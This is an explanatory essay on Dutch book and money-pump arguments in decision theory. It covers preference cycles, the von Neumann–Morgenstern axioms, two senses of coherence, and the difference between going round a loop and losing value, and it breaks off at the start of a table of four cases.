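# Dutch book arguments for coherent preferences: going round in circles versus losing value

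## Preferences, cycles, Dutch books and money pumps

Dutch book arguments and money-pump arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. An agent is anything with preferences over options, such as a person, a family or a firm. Both kinds of argument begin with an agent whose beliefs or preferences break some proposed rule of rationality. They then describe a series of bets or trades. The agent would accept each one on its own, but together they leave it with a loss it could have avoided. Defenders of these arguments infer from the possibility of this loss that every rational agent must follow the rule. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends each axiom of standard decision theory in this way, though for one axiom he finds only something close to a money pump.

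### Preferences and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Decision theorists define their terms using one comparison, in which an agent likes option A at least as much as option B. If this holds but the reverse does not, the agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. If neither holds, the agent has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. The example in *Money-Pump Arguments* is someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange. With a gap, as with indifference, the agent has no favourite, but adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish the two. Someone indifferent between the fruits will prefer the orange if it comes with a penny, while someone with a preferential gap may still be unable to compare them.

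An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it likes one at least as much as the other. They are transitive if, whenever it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it also likes A at least as much as C. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has a preference cycle (A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A), which violates transitivity.

Sensible people can have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference that a single lump of sugar makes. To limit his sugar intake, he prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he prefers three because he has a sweet tooth. Someone who adopts the majority's preferences can also end up with a cycle. If a third of the voters rank A over B over C, another third B over C over A, and the rest C over A over B, then two thirds favour A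 over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A.

The standard rules for options that involve chance come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Their four axioms apply to prospects, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, requires that if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery that gives some chance of A and otherwise C to one that gives the same chance of B and otherwise C. The fourth, continuity, requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, the agent prefers some lottery between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other lottery between A and C. Someone violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death, however tiny, for the second bar.

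Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when its preferences maximise the expected value of some function u, which assigns a number to each outcome. With p_X(o) for the probability of outcome o under prospect X, the agent likes X at least as much as Y if and only if

Σ u(o) p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) p_Y(o).

This u is the agent's utility function. It need not rise in proportion to money. A person can satisfy every axiom and still refuse to stake her only $1,000 on a 20 per cent chance of $10,000. The agent need not have u in mind either, since the theorem shows only that such a function exists. No such function exists for an agent with cyclic preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and no number is greater than itself.

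### The money pump

Arithmetic therefore rules out a utility function for cyclic preferences. We need a further argument to show that anything is wrong with an agent that lacks one, and the money pump is the best-known attempt. Suppose an agent with the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A holds A and has $10. A trader offers it three swaps in a row, at $1 each.

| Offer | What the agent has before | What it has after accepting |
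|---|---|---|
| A for C | A and $10 | C and $9 |
| C for B | C and $9 | B and $8 |
| B for A | B and $8 | A and $7 |

The agent accepts each offer because it prefers the new item to the old one by more than a dollar. It ends up with A and $7, when it could have kept A and $10 by refusing to trade. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can start again with the first offer.

The example works only if the fee is small enough. Gustafsson charges only for the last swap, from B to A−, where A− is A made slightly worse by the agent's own standards. He assumes that an agent who prefers A to B does so by some margin, so there is always an A− such that A ≻ A− ≻ B. Without that assumption, an agent could escape the pump by preferring never to pay for anything. The payment must be in something the agent cares about, which need not be money. In Gustafsson's view, a person who does not prefer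 having more money does nothing irrational by freely losing it.

Accepting all three swaps is a dominated strategy, meaning a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Turning the trader away leaves the agent with the same A and three more dollars. The definition compares only the outcomes of plans, so whether going round in a circle is itself a fault is a separate question. The definition also doesn't specify how the agent chooses. An agent that knows all the offers in advance can see where they lead and stop partway. Gustafsson concedes that this defeats the simple pump, then builds others for agents that plan ahead.

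By his account, the first money-pump example appeared in 1955. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring it. A department head offers Mr. S. a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the full post to the associate one, and the associate post to the assistant one, because each time the higher rank outweighs the small difference in salary. But he prefers the assistant post to the full one, because the salary difference between them is large enough to outweigh rank. The department head charges him $25 to switch from the assistant post to the associate one, and another $25 to switch to the full professorship. He then offers Mr. S. the assistant post again.

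The fees illustrate an objection that Davidson and colleagues had already made without them. They held that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever post he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show a man paying for what he could have kept for free, and he traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

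The 1955 paper also describes a loss that involves no fees. Davidson and colleagues imagine a man who regards each item in a long row as equal in value to its neighbour, but thinks the first better than the last. He will trade the first for the last through a series of even swaps. He ends up with something he considers worse than what he had, without ever returning to the first item.

### The Dutch book

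A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money however things turn out. The Dutch book argument concerns credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1, and assumes that they fix an agent's betting prices. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the same agent has credence 0.5 that it will not rain. It will then also pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the day stays dry. The two tickets cost $1.10 together, and exactly one of them will pay $1, so the agent loses 10 cents whatever the weather. Peterson's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the same example with the two credences swapped. If the credences had added up to less than 1, say 0.5 and 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from the agent for 90 cents and collected $1.

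The laws of probability require the two credences to sum to 1. More generally, they require that no credence be negative, that a tautology have credence 1, and that the credence in "P or Q", where P and Q cannot both be true, equal the sum of the credences in each. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek shows how a bookmaker can exploit a violation of each law. For the last law, suppose an agent prices the bet on "P or Q" at r, which is more than the sum of its prices p and q for the separate bets. The bookmaker sells the agent the joint bet and buys the separate ones from it. The agent loses r − (p + q) at the outset, and it must pay out anything it later wins on the joint bet to cover one of the separate bets. If r is less than p + q, the bookmaker reverses the trades.

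This result, the Dutch book theorem, gives people a reason to obey the laws of probability only if obeying them helps to avoid a Dutch book. Hájek compares it to a rule whose breakers will all eventually die, which is no reason to follow the rule, since those who follow it will die too. The converse theorem, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955, shows that obeying the laws does help. If an agent's betting prices obey them, no Dutch book exists at those prices.

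The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 that someone whose credences broke the laws of probability could have a book made against him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he mentioned this only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant it to show. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti reached the argument independently at almost the same time and published before Ramsey's paper appeared. The name "Dutch book" was in print by 1955, when Lehman attributed it to bookmakers, but its origin is obscure.

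Defenders of both arguments treat the possible loss as a symptom of a conflict already present in what the agent believes or wants, so neither argument depends on anyone actually losing money. An agent with faulty credences may never meet a clever bookmaker and, as noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can always refuse to bet. Gustafsson likewise says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. The loss has to come from the agent's own conflict, so the bookmaker or trader may not rely on better information than the agent has, because a well-informed trader can take money from perfectly rational people.

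In the strict sense, then, a Dutch book tests beliefs and a money pump tests preferences. Many writers use "Dutch book" for both, while Gustafsson counts Dutch books as money pumps for credences. The loose usage hides the fact that an agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain is safe from the weather bets but may still have Mr. S.'s preferences about jobs. It also hides a difference in timing. An agent with incoherent credences can buy both weather tickets at once, so the fault lies in what it believes at that moment, whereas a money pump needs a sequence of trades, during which the agent has time to change its mind.

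### Two senses of "coherent"

De Finetti called credences coherent when no Dutch book could exploit them. The Dutch book theorem and its converse make this equivalent to obeying the laws of probability, at least for finite sets of bets, so "coherent" can cover both ideas. Applied to preferences, the word can mean either obeying formal rules or being unexploitable, and preferences may meet one condition without the other.

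An agent is coherent in the loss-free sense if its preferences cannot lead it into a dominated strategy, such as one that leaves it with A and $7 when it could have had A and $10. It is coherent in the representable sense if there is a utility function for which it always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent is coherent in the second sense exactly when its preferences satisfy the four axioms.

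Some writers take the first sense to imply the second. The essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* answers the question "Why expected utility?" by presenting several members of what it describes as a large family of coherence theorems. The forum post *There are no coherence theorems* disputes that this family exists. It argues against the claim, common in AI safety writing for some fifteen years, that theorems show that any agent that cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the claim more precisely and offers a proof that it is false in general.

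The disagreement matters most for preferential gaps. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so no single utility function can represent a person who cannot rank the apple against the orange. Whether she will pay for something she could have kept depends on how she chooses between options she cannot rank. Gustafsson argues that gaps expose an agent to exploitation, but his argument needs premises about rational planning in addition to the axioms, and those premises are open to challenge.

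The choice of which sense of coherence to use also determines what we can ask about a flip-flopping agent, meaning one that ranks or chooses between the same two options differently at different times. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee on Mondays and coffee to tea on Tuesdays. No single utility function over "tea" and "coffee" fits both days, so he is not representable if the options are undated. If the options are dated, he can be represented by a function that ranks Monday's tea above Monday's coffee and Tuesday's coffee above Tuesday's tea. His rankings alone don't determine whether he is loss-free. If the café lets him change his order free of charge, he loses nothing. If he pays for each change, the answer depends on whether he could have had the same drinks on the same days for less.

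Davidson and colleagues had already considered this problem in 1955. They wrote that someone might object to transitivity because a person can prefer x to y and y to z at one time, and with good reason prefer z to x at another. They replied that x at the first time and x at the second are different alternatives. They made a related allowance for Mr. S., whose three choices they counted as evidence that his preferences are irrational. They would reconsider if they learned that, after the first two choices, he had changed his mind about how the full professorship compared with the assistant professorship.

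## The kinds of Dutch book failure

Philosophers use Dutch books to test beliefs and money pumps to test preferences. They also classify failures on these tests by whether the agent makes all its bets at once, whether it is certain to lose, whether the loss can recur, whether the agent had to accept each offer, and whether anyone gains. These distinctions affect what we can conclude about the agent from a loss.

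### What is at fault, and when

The rain book works because the agent's credences add up to more than 1, and the three-swap pump works because the agent's preferences form a cycle. An agent can also have a faulty rule for changing its credences when it learns something. The usual rule is conditionalization. If an agent learns only that E is true, its new credence in A should equal its earlier credence in A given E, which is its earlier credence in "A and E" divided by its earlier credence in E.

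David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents that plan to update by a rule other than conditionalization, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his prices in general form. Suppose that in the morning an agent has credence 0.5 that the barometer will fall by noon, and credence 0.8 that it will rain in the evening if the barometer falls. But the agent plans to have credence 0.6 in rain after seeing the barometer fall. A bookmaker can then offer it the following bets, each at a price the agent considers fair at the time.

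| When | What the agent does | Price | What the bet pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Buys | 40 cents | $1 if the barometer falls and it rains |
| Morning | Buys | 40 cents | 80 cents if the barometer does not fall |
| Morning | Buys | 10 cents | 20 cents if the barometer falls |
| Noon, if the barometer has fallen | Sells | 60 cents | $1 if it rains |

The morning tickets cost 90 cents. If the barometer doesn't fall, the agent collects 80 cents and has lost 10 cents. If it does fall, the agent collects 20 cents on the third ticket and 60 cents for the bet it sells at noon. Anything it wins on the first ticket in the evening goes to the buyer of the noon bet, so it has again lost 10 cents.

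This agent's credences can obey the laws of probability both before and after it updates them. The fault is in its plan for updating. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker can guarantee a profit only if the agent has committed itself in advance to breaking the updating rule in a particular way.

Philosophers call a book synchronic if the agent could make all the bets at the same time, as with the two weather tickets, and diachronic if the bets have to come at different times, as in Lewis's case. Some critics object that even a synchronic book takes a few moments to arrange, during which the agent might change its mind. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, finds this objection weak, because stating two contradictory beliefs also takes time, and we don't excuse a person for contradicting herself just because she may have changed her mind between sentences.

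The three-swap pump is harder to classify. The agent has all three of its cyclic preferences at once, so the alleged fault exists at a single moment, but the trader needs a sequence of trades to exploit it. Armendt therefore describes the money pump as a more clearly diachronic argument for a synchronic rule. The argument works only if the agent's preferences stay the same while it trades. If they change between swaps, an agent could make the same three trades without ever having cyclic preferences.

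### Certain, possible and repeated losses

The agent in the rain book loses whatever happens. In a semi-Dutch book, which Shimony introduced in 1955, the agent can at best break even and might lose. Suppose a woman is completely certain that her train will leave on time, and pays $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. She will either get her dollar back or lose it. Shimony argues against being certain of anything that one's evidence doesn't logically guarantee. Hájek objects that the woman can consistently dismiss the possible loss, because she is certain that the train won't be late. The agent in the rain book can't do this, because she loses in both of the outcomes she considers possible.

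A money pump can also involve a merely possible loss. Gustafsson considers agents that care only about things that come in indivisible units, such as coins of the smallest denomination. For such an agent, there may be no A− that is worse than A but still better than B, because giving up even one coin is too much. The exploiter can then replace A with a lottery between A and A minus one coin. The agent might still end up with A, but it cannot end up with anything better, and the exploiter risks nothing.

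A certain loss is not always a sign of irrationality. Water is necessarily H₂O, so anyone who bets against this must lose, but a person who knows no chemistry may reasonably be unsure of it. Choosing a certain loss can also be sensible when the alternatives are worse. In Hájek's example, losing a penny for sure is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. Patrick Maher therefore distinguishes accepting a sure loss from choosing a dominated act, and holds that only the second is irrational. The agent in the standard pump is at fault because it could have had the same A and kept its money.

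The pump also differs from the rain book in that the trader can run it again from the same starting point. The weather tickets expire at the end of the day, and the bookmaker has to sell new ones tomorrow. But a single book can still cause a large loss, because a bookmaker who chooses the stakes can set them high enough for a tiny error in the agent's credences to ruin the agent. The two therefore differ more in the structure of the loss than in its size.

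### Forced and permitted trades, with and without an exploiter

Gustafsson and Espinoza (2010) distinguish forcing from non-forcing money pumps. A money pump is forcing if the agent strictly prefers each trade to refusing it. It is non-forcing if at some step the agent's preferences permit the trade but don't require it. For example, suppose the person who cannot compare an apple with an orange has an apple and a penny. Her preferences permit her to swap both for an orange, and then swap the orange for an apple. She would end up a penny worse off, but she could just as reasonably have refused either swap.

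Whether a pump is forcing also depends on how the agent chooses. An agent that treats each offer as if it were its only choice has to accept all three swaps in the standard pump. Gustafsson compares it with an agent that first asks which of the available outcomes A, A−, B and C it could reasonably aim for. His rule excludes an outcome if the agent prefers some other available outcome both to it and to everything it is preferred to. This excludes A−, because A is better, but leaves A, B and C. The agent may therefore aim for A and refuse to trade. It may also aim for B and accept two swaps. It can then no longer keep A for free, and it pays to swap B for A−, which it prefers. The pump is therefore forcing for the first agent but not for the second.

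A Dutch book is non-forcing if the bookmaker charges exactly what the agent thinks each ticket is worth, because the agent then has no preference between buying and not buying. If he instead offers a small discount, selling the rain ticket for 59 cents and the dry ticket for 49, the agent strictly prefers to buy each one and still loses 8 cents overall.

Most of the examples have an exploiter, but the loss doesn't require one. Hájek notes that the bookmaker could be "a bumbling idiot or a kindly benefactor" who sells the losing combination of bets by accident. There may also be no second party. A tenant with cyclic preferences over three empty flats in her building might carry her furniture from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. If she minds the effort, she is worse off than if she had stayed in A, and nobody has gained from her loss. De Finetti, by contrast, described a version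 of the Dutch book as a two-player game in which one player wins precisely what the other loses.

### What the loss is supposed to show

On the practical reading, a Dutch book or money pump is a harm, so we should avoid the beliefs or preferences that expose us to it. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes the general pattern, in which philosophers judge states of mind by the choices they lead to.

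One problem with this reading is that a mere possibility of harm is a poor reason to change one's beliefs. Hájek points out that you can die painfully in Venice only if you go there, but that isn't a good reason to stay away. You would want to know how likely such a death is. The agent can also profit from the same credences. If a bookmaker takes the opposite side of the weather bets, buying both tickets for $1.10 and collecting $1, the agent makes a certain profit of 10 cents. Hájek calls this a Czech book. His remedy is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent agent can then also take any sure gains on offer, and only an incoherent agent is open to sure losses.

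The harm is more pressing if the agent is forced to bet. Suppose she must announce a price for a bet on a mathematical statement, and her opponent then chooses the side and the stakes. She knows that the statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but has no idea which. If she announces 0.5, she exposes herself to a certain loss, whereas if she announces 0 or 1, she might be right and avoid it. Yet 0.5 seems to be the reasonable degree of confidence for her to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this kind of case to show that the prudent price can differ from the rational degree of belief.

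David Christensen makes a similar point by imagining a Bayesian Thought Police who torture everyone whose credences break the laws of probability. People would have a practical reason to obey these laws, but that would not show whether the laws are correct standards for belief. Christensen (1996) observes that the step from guaranteed betting losses to a constraint on rational belief has seemed to many a non sequitur.

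Ramsey's remarks suggest a reading that avoids these difficulties, and Brian Skyrms and Armendt have developed it. Ramsey wrote that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, his choices would depend on the precise form in which he was offered his options, "which would be absurd". On this reading, the bookmaker is a dramatic device for exposing an inconsistency. Someone who buys both weather tickets pays $1.10 for a guaranteed dollar in two parts, but she would pay only $1 for the same dollar in one piece. Armendt calls this divided-mind inconsistency, which means giving the same thing two different choice-guiding evaluations at the same time.

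The possibility of a Czech book is therefore no objection to this reading. Armendt also allows that an agent might have good reason to put up with the inconsistency, for instance because someone will reward her for it. The inconsistency would still be a flaw in her judgements, though not necessarily a reason to blame her.

Not every violation looks like a case of giving one thing two different values. Someone who isn't certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, because she hasn't heard that anyone has proved it, has made only one judgement about it. For a simple tautology, Armendt answers that a bet that must pay $1 is the same as a gift of $1, so pricing the two differently is inconsistent. Hájek asks whether failing to notice that two descriptions are equivalent is an inconsistency or only a lack of logical knowledge.

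Preference cycles fit this reading less well than credences do. Ramsey counted transitivity among the laws of preference and treated breaking them as inconsistency. But an agent with the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A ranks A above B and below C without putting two prices on A. Those rankings conflict with ranking B above C only if we already accept that preferences must form a single order. A defender of transitivity therefore can't simply use the explanation that works for the weather tickets.

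In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), Christensen rejects both readings for beliefs. He argues that the defect lies in the beliefs themselves, and that bad betting preferences are a symptom we can use to diagnose it, because beliefs do much more than guide choices. Someone's confidence that there is an intruder in the house explains her fear as well as her bets, and a being with no preferences could still be more confident of some things than of others.

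Christensen's version of the argument concerns what he calls a simple agent, who values only money and values each dollar equally. Her credences justify her in regarding certain bets as fair. If her credence in P is 2/3, for example, she should regard as fair a bet that wins her $1 if P is true and loses her $2 if it is false. If her credences break the laws of probability, they justify a set of bets that together are certain to lose her money. Since money is all she values, something has gone wrong by her own standards, and Christensen concludes that the beliefs that justified the bets are defective. He extends this conclusion to everyone because he sees no reason to think the defect depends on the agent's unusually simple tastes.

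This last step is the weakest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the argument finds fault with a combination of beliefs and preferences, and that the same beliefs might be harmless when combined with other preferences. Christensen himself claims only that the argument gives intuitive support, not that it is conclusive. We also can't apply his diagnosis to money pumps in the same way, because with a preference cycle we are evaluating the preferences themselves, and there is no separate belief for them to be a symptom of.

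### Schick's objection to packages of bets

The bookmaker's profit depends on the agent accepting several bets, and the usual argument assumes that an agent who finds each bet acceptable will accept them all. In *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), Frederic Schick argued that she need not, because the value of a package of bets may differ from the sum of their separate values.

Armendt sets out where the assumption enters. Suppose P and Q cannot both be true, and that each bet pays $1 if it wins. Writing V for the value the agent gives to a bet, the argument needs

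V(bet on P) + V(bet on Q) = V(both bets together) = V(bet on "P or Q").

The right-hand equation is hard to deny, because the pair of bets and the single bet pay the same amounts in the same circumstances. Schick disputes the left-hand one. Suppose the agent would pay 30 cents for either bet alone, but only 50 cents for the pair or for the bet on "P or Q". The bookmaker plans to sell her the two separate bets for 60 cents and buy the bet on "P or Q" from her for 50. But once she has the bet on P, she will pay only 20 cents more for the bet on Q. She values the pair and the bet on "P or Q" equally throughout, so the bookmaker gets only 50 cents for the two bets and makes no profit.

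Reasonable people do value bets this way. In one of Armendt's examples, a man has $2 and needs $1 for the bus, though he would rather take a cab for $6. He would risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a six, and he would accept the same bet on a five. He won't take both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk. Bets can interfere with each other in other ways too. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines an agent who has already placed a large bet that she will buy no more bets today. She may then refuse almost any further bet, however confident she is of winning it.

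An obvious reply is to replace dollars with units of utility, so that the prizes already reflect the value of not having to walk home. This solves the problem of the bus fare. However, the usual way to define such units is to prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms has a utility function. Hájek notes that such a proof already provides an argument for obeying the laws of probability, and so may make the Dutch book unnecessary. A critic can also ask whether the axioms assume the additivity they are supposed to justify. Skyrms accepts that the two arguments are linked, but concludes, in a passage of *Coherence* that Armendt quotes, that a serious critic of Dutch books has to question utility theory as well.

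Another way to avoid the problem is to consider Christensen's simple agent, who values her millionth dollar as much as her first. Winning or losing one bet therefore doesn't change what another is worth to her. This makes the package assumption plausible for her, but the argument then depends on a doubtful generalization from her to everyone else. Hájek sees a general dilemma. If we consider only bets that don't interfere with each other, there may be no Dutch book against an agent whose only incoherent credences concern propositions where interference occurs.

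Armendt replies more directly that it doesn't matter if buying one bet changes the value of the next, because the argument concerns the agent's valuations at a single time. He then asks why anyone would value a pair of bets at less than the sum of its parts. The natural reason is that two losses together hurt more than twice as much as one. But then a $2 bet on a six should also be less than twice as attractive as a $1 bet on a six, which conflicts with the argument's assumption that an agent's betting odds don't vary with the stakes. The critic is therefore objecting to the idea that betting odds can represent degrees of belief, and hasn't found a separate mistake about packages.

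This explains the bus-fare cases better than the opposite cases. Someone might pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow policies that together cover the same risks, and the fear of combined losses doesn't explain that. Armendt admits that he can't rule such cases out, though he thinks they are less common. He is defending the Dutch book as an illustration of how beliefs guide choices, so his position allows some exceptions that would defeat a proof that every rational agent must obey the laws of probability.

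The package assumption looks even less plausible for infinitely many bets. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) describe an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them without penalty, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave the Garden of Eden. She does better to eat any given piece, whatever she decides about the others, but eating them all leaves her much worse off. They conclude that an agent can be perfectly rational and still be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book.

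Schick made the same objection to money pumps, where it has more force, as Armendt concedes. An agent may be willing to pay $1 for each of three swaps considered separately, but together the swaps would cost it $3 and leave it with the A it already has. Armendt can't set this aside by appealing to a single time, because the trades come one after another and the agent can remember what it has paid. The trader's profit therefore depends on the agent considering each trade in isolation, though the objection doesn't make the cycle rational.

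Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that even a fully successful Dutch book argument would constrain only an agent's credences, not its preferences. The Dutch book theorems therefore can't show that an agent must be coherent in the representable sense. Showing that preferences must be complete or transitive requires money pumps or some other argument.

The table shows how all the distinctions apply to the rain book, the three-swap pump and the barometer book when the agent considers each offer separately.

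| | Rain book | Three-swap pump | Barometer book |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at fault | Credences that add up to more than 1 | A preference cycle | The rule for updating credences |
| Timing of the bets or trades | All at once | One after another, while preferences stay the same | Three in the morning, and a fourth at noon if the barometer falls |
| Certainty of the loss | Certain, whatever the weather | Certain once the agent has made the swaps | Certain if the agent follows its plan |
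| Can it be repeated? | Only with new tickets | Yes, from the same starting point | Only with new bets and new evidence |
| Forced or permitted | Permitted at the exact prices, forced with a small discount | Forced | Permitted at the exact prices, forced with a small discount |
| Who gains | The bookmaker | The trader, or nobody if the cost is effort | The bookmaker |

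## Going round a loop and losing value

An agent that accepts all three swaps in the standard pump goes from A through C and B back to A, and ends up $3 poorer. Going round in a circle and losing money can each happen without the other. The blogger nostalgebraist distinguishes the two in *a confusion about preference orderings*, a forum post about how to read diagrams of an agent's preferences.

### The circle and the corkscrew

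In these diagrams, each letter stands for a state of the world, and each arrow points from one state to another that the agent prefers. A state includes everything the agent cares about, which is also how Gustafsson defines a final outcome. The agent has no further preferences about its route between states or how often it has visited them. If it did, the diagram would need extra states, such as "A, reached by way of C".

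An agent that has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and cares about nothing else will move from A to C, then to B, and then back to A. Since A contains everything that matters to the agent, returning there leaves it no worse off by its own standards, even after 10,000 rounds. Nostalgebraist argues that anyone who calls the circling bad for this agent has lost track of what it prefers.

The agent in the money pump also cares about money, so the states have to include it. The agent starts at A with $10 and moves to C with $9, B with $8 and A with $7. In nostalgebraist's picture this path is a corkscrew, and each turn brings the agent back to the same letter with $3 less.

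The preferences over these four states still form a cycle, because the agent prefers A with $10 to A with $7. If it could act on that preference by creating $3 from nothing, it would be back where it started, and the pump would be as harmless as the bare circle, with one more step. nostalgebraist draws a solid arrow for a preferred move that the agent can make and a dashed arrow for one that it can't, so the arrow from A with $7 to A with $10 is dashed.

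So the harm depends on the money not coming back, which is a fact about the world. People forget they are assuming this because it is so obvious, but it is occasionally false. Suppose a man has cyclic preferences about three household chores and pays his wife $1 for each of three swaps. If they share a bank account, he goes all the way round the loop and their balance stays the same.

The difference between wanting a move and being able to make it also matters for agents without cycles. In another of the diagrams, an agent can reach its favourite state only by passing through one it likes less than its present state. It should still go, even though the first step runs against an arrow. An arrow therefore shows which of two states the agent prefers, but the agent won't necessarily follow the arrows at every step. Nostalgebraist infers from this that an agent able to plan would not follow the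 arrows down the corkscrew, which is a separate claim about foresight.

Several commenters on the post objected that decision theorists don't usually apply preferences to states an agent passes through. One suggested that the stereotypical cycle concerns how the world will be at some fixed future time. On this view, the agent in a pump is trading claims on A, B and C, like someone who changes a booking several times before travelling.

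Suppose a tenant has cyclic preferences about which of three flats she will live in next year. If she changes her booking three times for free, she ends up with the flat she first chose and has lost nothing. She would end up with the same flat but less money if she had to pay a fee for each change.

### Defining waste and leaks

Waste means using up a resource, such as time, energy or money, whether or not the agent minds. An observer could measure it with a stopwatch or a bank statement without knowing what the agent wants.

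A leak, by contrast, is a loss by the agent's own standards. The word comes from informal forum usage and has no settled technical meaning, so it needs a definition. An agent leaks if:

- it ends up with an outcome X−;
- X− is the same as another outcome X, except that it is worse in some respect the agent cares about, so that the agent prefers X; and
- the agent could have had X by following another plan that was available to it at the start.

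In the three-swap pump, X is A with $10 and X− is A with $7. A leak is the plainest kind of dominated strategy.

The comparison has to be between A− and A. If we counted a leak whenever the agent ended up with something worse than another available outcome, every choice under a preference cycle would count as one. An agent that ends up with A could have had C, which it prefers. If it ends up with C, it could have had B, and if it ends up with B, it could have had A. The test therefore couldn't distinguish an agent that sends the trader away and keeps its $10 from one that pays him $3.

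The looser test would also beg the question against someone who thinks cyclic preferences can be reasonable, because that person already accepts that each option ranks below another. She should find it harder to defend ending up with A and $7 instead of A and $10. The preference for $10 over $7 isn't part of the cycle over A, B and C, and the agent holds it as firmly as anyone else.

Gustafsson's test for exploitation is narrower than the test for a leak. He asks whether the agent knowingly paid for something it could have kept for free by turning down every offer. In one of his examples, an agent that starts with A can end up with C−, though different choices would have given it C. This is a leak, but the agent never had C to keep, and it prefers C− to A. Gustafsson doesn't count this as exploitation, partly because the trader may have to give up C to get his fee.

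Another of his reasons for the narrower test comes from endless series of offers. Suppose a trader keeps offering an agent more money, on the condition that if it never stops accepting, it must return everything and pay a fee. An agent that stops after ten offers could have had an eleventh payment by stopping one offer later. The same is true whenever it stops, and if it never stops, it does worst of all. Whatever it does, it ends up with less than it could have had, although all it wants is more money rather than less. Losing value in this way is therefore evidence against an agent's preferences only when some available plan would have avoided the loss. With a finite list of plans and ordinary preferences about money, there is always such a plan.

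### When waste becomes a leak

In an example from forum discussions, an agent is in a room with apples, bananas and carrots in different corners. It would rather be near the apples than the bananas, the bananas than the carrots, and the carrots than the apples. If it acts on each preference in turn, it will walk from the apples to the carrots, then to the bananas, then back to the apples, and it may keep circling forever.

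Each lap wastes time and energy. But if the agent has no other use for them, it loses nothing of value. It is back beside the apples and isn't missing anything it wants.

Now suppose the agent hopes to carry a heavy crate upstairs in the evening. Each lap leaves it with less strength for the crate, which matters to it even if it doesn't mind being tired. People usually value money in the same way, for what it can buy rather than for its own sake. The case is different if the agent would have lost the resource anyway. A passenger who walks round the platform until her train arrives uses up twenty minutes, but she couldn't have saved them for later.

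It also matters whether the agent wants the trip. A child who loves running is no worse off beside the apples after a run than before it. How far an agent can excuse a loss by claiming to like the trip depends on which preferences we should allow it to have.

Finally, the better version must have been available. A night watchman walks from the front gate to the back gate to the side gate and round again. He wants to save his legs and takes no pleasure in the walk, so in both respects he resembles an agent that leaks. But his employer pays him only if he makes his rounds. His walking is waste but not a leak, because he could never have earned the same wages while resting his legs.

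In the fruit example, an agent that walks for ever never reaches a final position. Each time it gets back to the apples, we can compare it with an agent that stayed there and saved its energy. For the walk as a whole, we have to compare two histories, one spent beside the apples and the other spent moving among all three foods. The second history differs from the first in more than lost energy, because it includes time beside the carrots, which the agent prefers to the apples.

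It is doubtful that endless walking loses value for an agent that cares about where it is at every moment. But an agent that cares only about where it is at six o'clock has plainly lost value if it is then beside the apples with aching feet. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post drew a similar distinction between intransitive preferences, which they called self-contradictory, and a wish to travel endlessly from Chicago to New York to San Francisco and back, which they thought might be silly and wasteful but not illogical.

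The energy the agent spends on walking turns into heat, which nobody gains, while the $3 it loses in the pump goes to the trader. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley reserves the words "exploited", "money-pumped" and "Dutch-booked" for cases in which the agent's loss is someone else's gain.

The loss is a leak either way, but the difference affects how often the agent will lose. A trader who profits from the agent's preferences has a reason to seek it out and repeat the offers, whereas nobody gains by arranging apples, bananas and carrots to tire a passer-by. An agent with cyclic preferences could go years without being exploited if nobody around it knows about them, but traders who do know could make it poor within a day. The trader could also return the $3, while nobody can return the energy the agent has spent.

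### Four cases

A behavioural loop and a leak can occur together, separately or not at all. In three of these cases, the agent has the usual preferences, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, would pay more than a dollar for each swap to an item it prefers, and starts with A and $10.

| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
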